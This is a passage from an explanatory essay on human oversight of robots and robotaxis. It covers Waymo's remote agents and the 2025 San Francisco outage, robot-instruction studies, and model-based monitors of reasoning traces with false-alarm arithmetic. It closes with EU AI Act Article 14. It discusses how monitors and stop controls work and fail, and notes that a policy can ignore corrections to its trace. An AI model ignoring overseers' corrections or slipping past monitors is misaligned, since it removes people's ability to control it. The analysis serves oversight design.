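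So Waymo has divided the work much as the time available would suggest, and the results are good on the fast part, which doesn't depend on operators reading anything. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

The agents mostly look at pictures. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, they receive live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect. These suit the question "Is the lane ahead blocked?" because a person can understand a photograph much faster than a paragraph. But they don't show what the car predicts or why it prefers one path, so an agent can correct the car's understanding of the road without learning what the car was going to do with it.

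*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, criticises all seven for not disclosing how often people help. It also discusses transmission delay at length. At Waymo, the one-way delay is typically 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. This seems minor when agents only give advice, because a car at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, while the agent needs seconds to look at the images and answer. The delay matters far more when somebody drives remotely, which Tesla told the senator its staff can do at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

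All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a finding by US crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The assurance is most reliable when the car has its own evidence against the advice, such as detecting a cyclist in the path an agent suggests. If the car sends a question because it can't determine the answer itself, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

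Relying on the machine to ask questions also fails when it is wrong but not unsure. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Nusca reports that several had entered an active construction closure, and one had tried to get round police cars that were slowing the traffic. If the cars did not recognise the closure, it would not have prompted them to send a request. A readout that a human agent could inspect at any time might help, but somebody would have to be looking at it, and the job of Waymo's agents is to answer requests.

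### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

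*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power failure. Emergency services also had trouble reaching a person. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, including one with a 53-minute wait.

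Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The arithmetic of queues supports the point. If cars send r requests a minute, and each of n agents needs t minutes for one, then

growth of the queue per minute = r − n/t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request. They can answer 210 requests a minute, and as long as fewer arrive, nobody waits long. If 300 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 90 every minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four minutes. A real service can also run without long waits for months and then fail within minutes, because one event can cause hundreds of cars to send the same request.

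The power outage also hit mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out. This made matters worse because agents can't examine camera images they don't receive. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, observed that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who answers one car's question at a time would struggle to notice this.

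Wang reports that Waymo's remedy was a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional power failure, after which cars at dark signals no longer need to contact an agent. One person then makes a decision that would otherwise have taken hundreds of answers from agents. This is sensible and probably generalises: when many machines face the same question, an operator can do more by changing a rule than by reading their states one by one. But she will no longer be looking at individual junctions, so she may miss one where the rule is wrong.

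### Whether ordinary words reach the robot

Suppose the owner reads the trace in time, judges it correctly, and says, "Mind the carpet!" Another person would know what to do. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured how well current robot policies can act on such instructions.

Xu and Wu showed fifty people videos of fifteen tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another human for each one. To analyse the resulting 750 instructions, Xu and Wu divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. Putting a banana and an apple in a bowl is two events with six parts. "Put the fruit in the bowl" mentions all six parts, but the listener has to look around to find out which objects are fruit, and the sentence describes one movement when the task needs two.

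| | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Length of instruction | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Parts mentioned in some way | 95% | 74% |
| Parts named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separate movements stated, as a share of those needed | 100% | 21% |

As tasks grow, people leave more to the listener. Xu and Wu then varied the wording of the instructions for 120 simulated tasks and ran three policies on them. They give the most detail on the results for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Every instruction in the next table still listed the movements one at a time.

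| Wording | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything named | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| Object and destination described | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| Result named | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| Object and destination left out | "Put it away" | 26.9% |
| Purpose named | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The policy performed well when it had to find "the yellow fruit", but its successes fell by two fifths when it had to work out what a purpose required. Compressing several movements into one phrase with a collective description, such as "all the yellow objects", lowered success by 10.4 points on tasks that allowed it, even when the actions and destinations were stated. The other two policies showed the same pattern.

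"Mind the carpet!" states a purpose but no action. Barker and Leonetti's sentence about taking the wine the long way round via the hallway would serve the owner better, because it specifies the object, the movement and the route. But people are unlikely to speak in that much detail under time pressure, so a hurried correction is short as well as late.

Two further results bear on mid-task corrections. Giving the robot one command at a time worked better than giving it the full list at the start, and raised the success rate of the weakest policy, π0-FAST, from 8.2% to 19.5%. This is encouraging because an operator who intervenes usually wants one thing done now. But returning the arm to its starting position before each command also raised success, by 11.8 points for π0.5. A robot interrupted halfway through a reach is in the kind of unfamiliar position that the reset removed. Xu and Wu tested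 instructions, not corrections, so the size of this effect on a real correction is unknown.

Ordinary wording works much better if something translates it first. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes a program to control a robot arm. When the program fails, a person says what went wrong, for example that the grasp was too high. The model compares this with a record of which steps the program ran, finds the part responsible and rewrites it. It also stores the lesson for later tasks. After at most five corrections from an expert on each of eight tasks, the arm succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts, compared with 29 of 80 for π0.5, which had no way to accept such corrections. In a study with six other people, lessons from one task reduced the average number of requests for help on a similar one from 4.67 to 0.83.

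In ARCHITECT, the text a person corrects is translated into the program that moves the arm, so the robot can't bypass a correction the way a model can bypass a correction to its reasoning trace. The drawback is that people make corrections after the robot has failed. That is fine for a misplaced cup or a drawer left open, but if the robot spills wine on a carpet, a correction can only help prevent the next spill.

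### Pointing, drawing and stopping

*Guide, Think, Act* measured how much a mark on the camera image adds to a detailed verbal description.

| Help given to the robot | Unfamiliar objects | Similar objects nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Description and a point | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Description and a box | 56.9% | 43.7% |

A box helped most when the robot did not recognize the object, and a point helped most when it had to tell one object from its neighbour. A simulator placed these marks exactly, so a person tapping on a small screen would probably gain less. Pointing is also quick, and the owner can do it while she is still working out how to describe the glass.

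Drawing a path is closer to what she needs for the carpet, but the evidence that it helps is weak. On tasks with obstacles or narrow paths, a drawn path raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.5%. The experimenters generated each path as a straight line from the gripper to the target, which doesn't show a robot how to go around an obstacle. A hand-drawn detour might work better, but nobody has shown that it does.

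An operator can't express a reason or a condition, such as "only if the glass is full", by pointing or drawing, so she needs a sentence for that. All of these methods go through the policy, which may misinterpret a mark or a word.

A stop button can avoid this if its designers connect it directly to the motors. It works even if the policy has misunderstood everything, and the operator doesn't need to know what the robot should have done. It suits an operator who can tell from a warning or the robot's movement that something is wrong but has no time to find out what. But stopping is harmless only where standing still is harmless, and the trouble with the San Francisco cars was that they had stopped. The wine robot might spill the glass by braking hard at the carpet's edge, so a better button would make it slow down gently and hold the glass level. Waymo's driverless cars are similarly designed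 to look for a safe place to pull over if they lose their connection.

### Letting another model read

A model can read forty words in much less than ten seconds, and it can read every trace from every robot without lapses in attention. TRUST uses a model to correct text as the policy writes it. With this correction, there were fewer collisions on difficult driving clips, but a robot arm performed no better. For fast machines, using a model may be the only way to have the text read before the machine acts.

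It doesn't remove the people, because someone has to decide what happens after an alarm. Suppose one trace in 10,000 describes something dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 traces there are 10 dangerous ones:

| | Traces | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm goes to an operator, she faces a long queue of false alarms, and the behaviour of the blackjack players and image labellers suggests that she'll start to agree with whatever the screen recommends. If each alarm stops the machine, about 1,000 harmless robots stop for every nine dangerous ones. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous robots. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many unnecessary stops to accept to prevent one spill, and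 that decision belongs to the owner or the company.

A model that reads well may still give poor corrections. Chen and colleagues ran ARCHITECT with a vision-language model in place of the human expert. The arm succeeded in 30 of 80 attempts with the model's corrections and in 65 with the expert's. The model's corrections worked as well as the expert's for putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket. On three harder tasks, such as finding a banana under a cloth, the arm never succeeded with the model's corrections but succeeded in 70% to 80% of attempts with the expert's. A model might therefore handle routine checks and pass difficult cases to a person, if it can tell which ones are difficult.

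A second model that reads the robot's trace is also limited by the weaknesses of the text. If the trace omits the carpet, reading it faster won't reveal the carpet. The model could notice the omission by comparing the trace with the camera image, which a busy owner probably wouldn't do. But that comparison would not show that the robot gives no weight to stains.

### What European law asks of the overseer

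Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the circumstances, the person in charge must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
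- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties match the steps from noticing to intervening fairly well. They don't require a system to write out its reasoning, and a provider could not satisfy them with a reasoning trace alone. If a policy wrote a clear trace but ignored corrections to it, the trace would help an overseer interpret the system, but the overseer could not override anything by editing the text. The duties also refer to a "safe state", and stopping a system does not always put it in one. For example, a car that halts in a dark junction with an ambulance behind it is not in a safe state.

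The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 14 does not directly bind the operator of a robotaxi, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.
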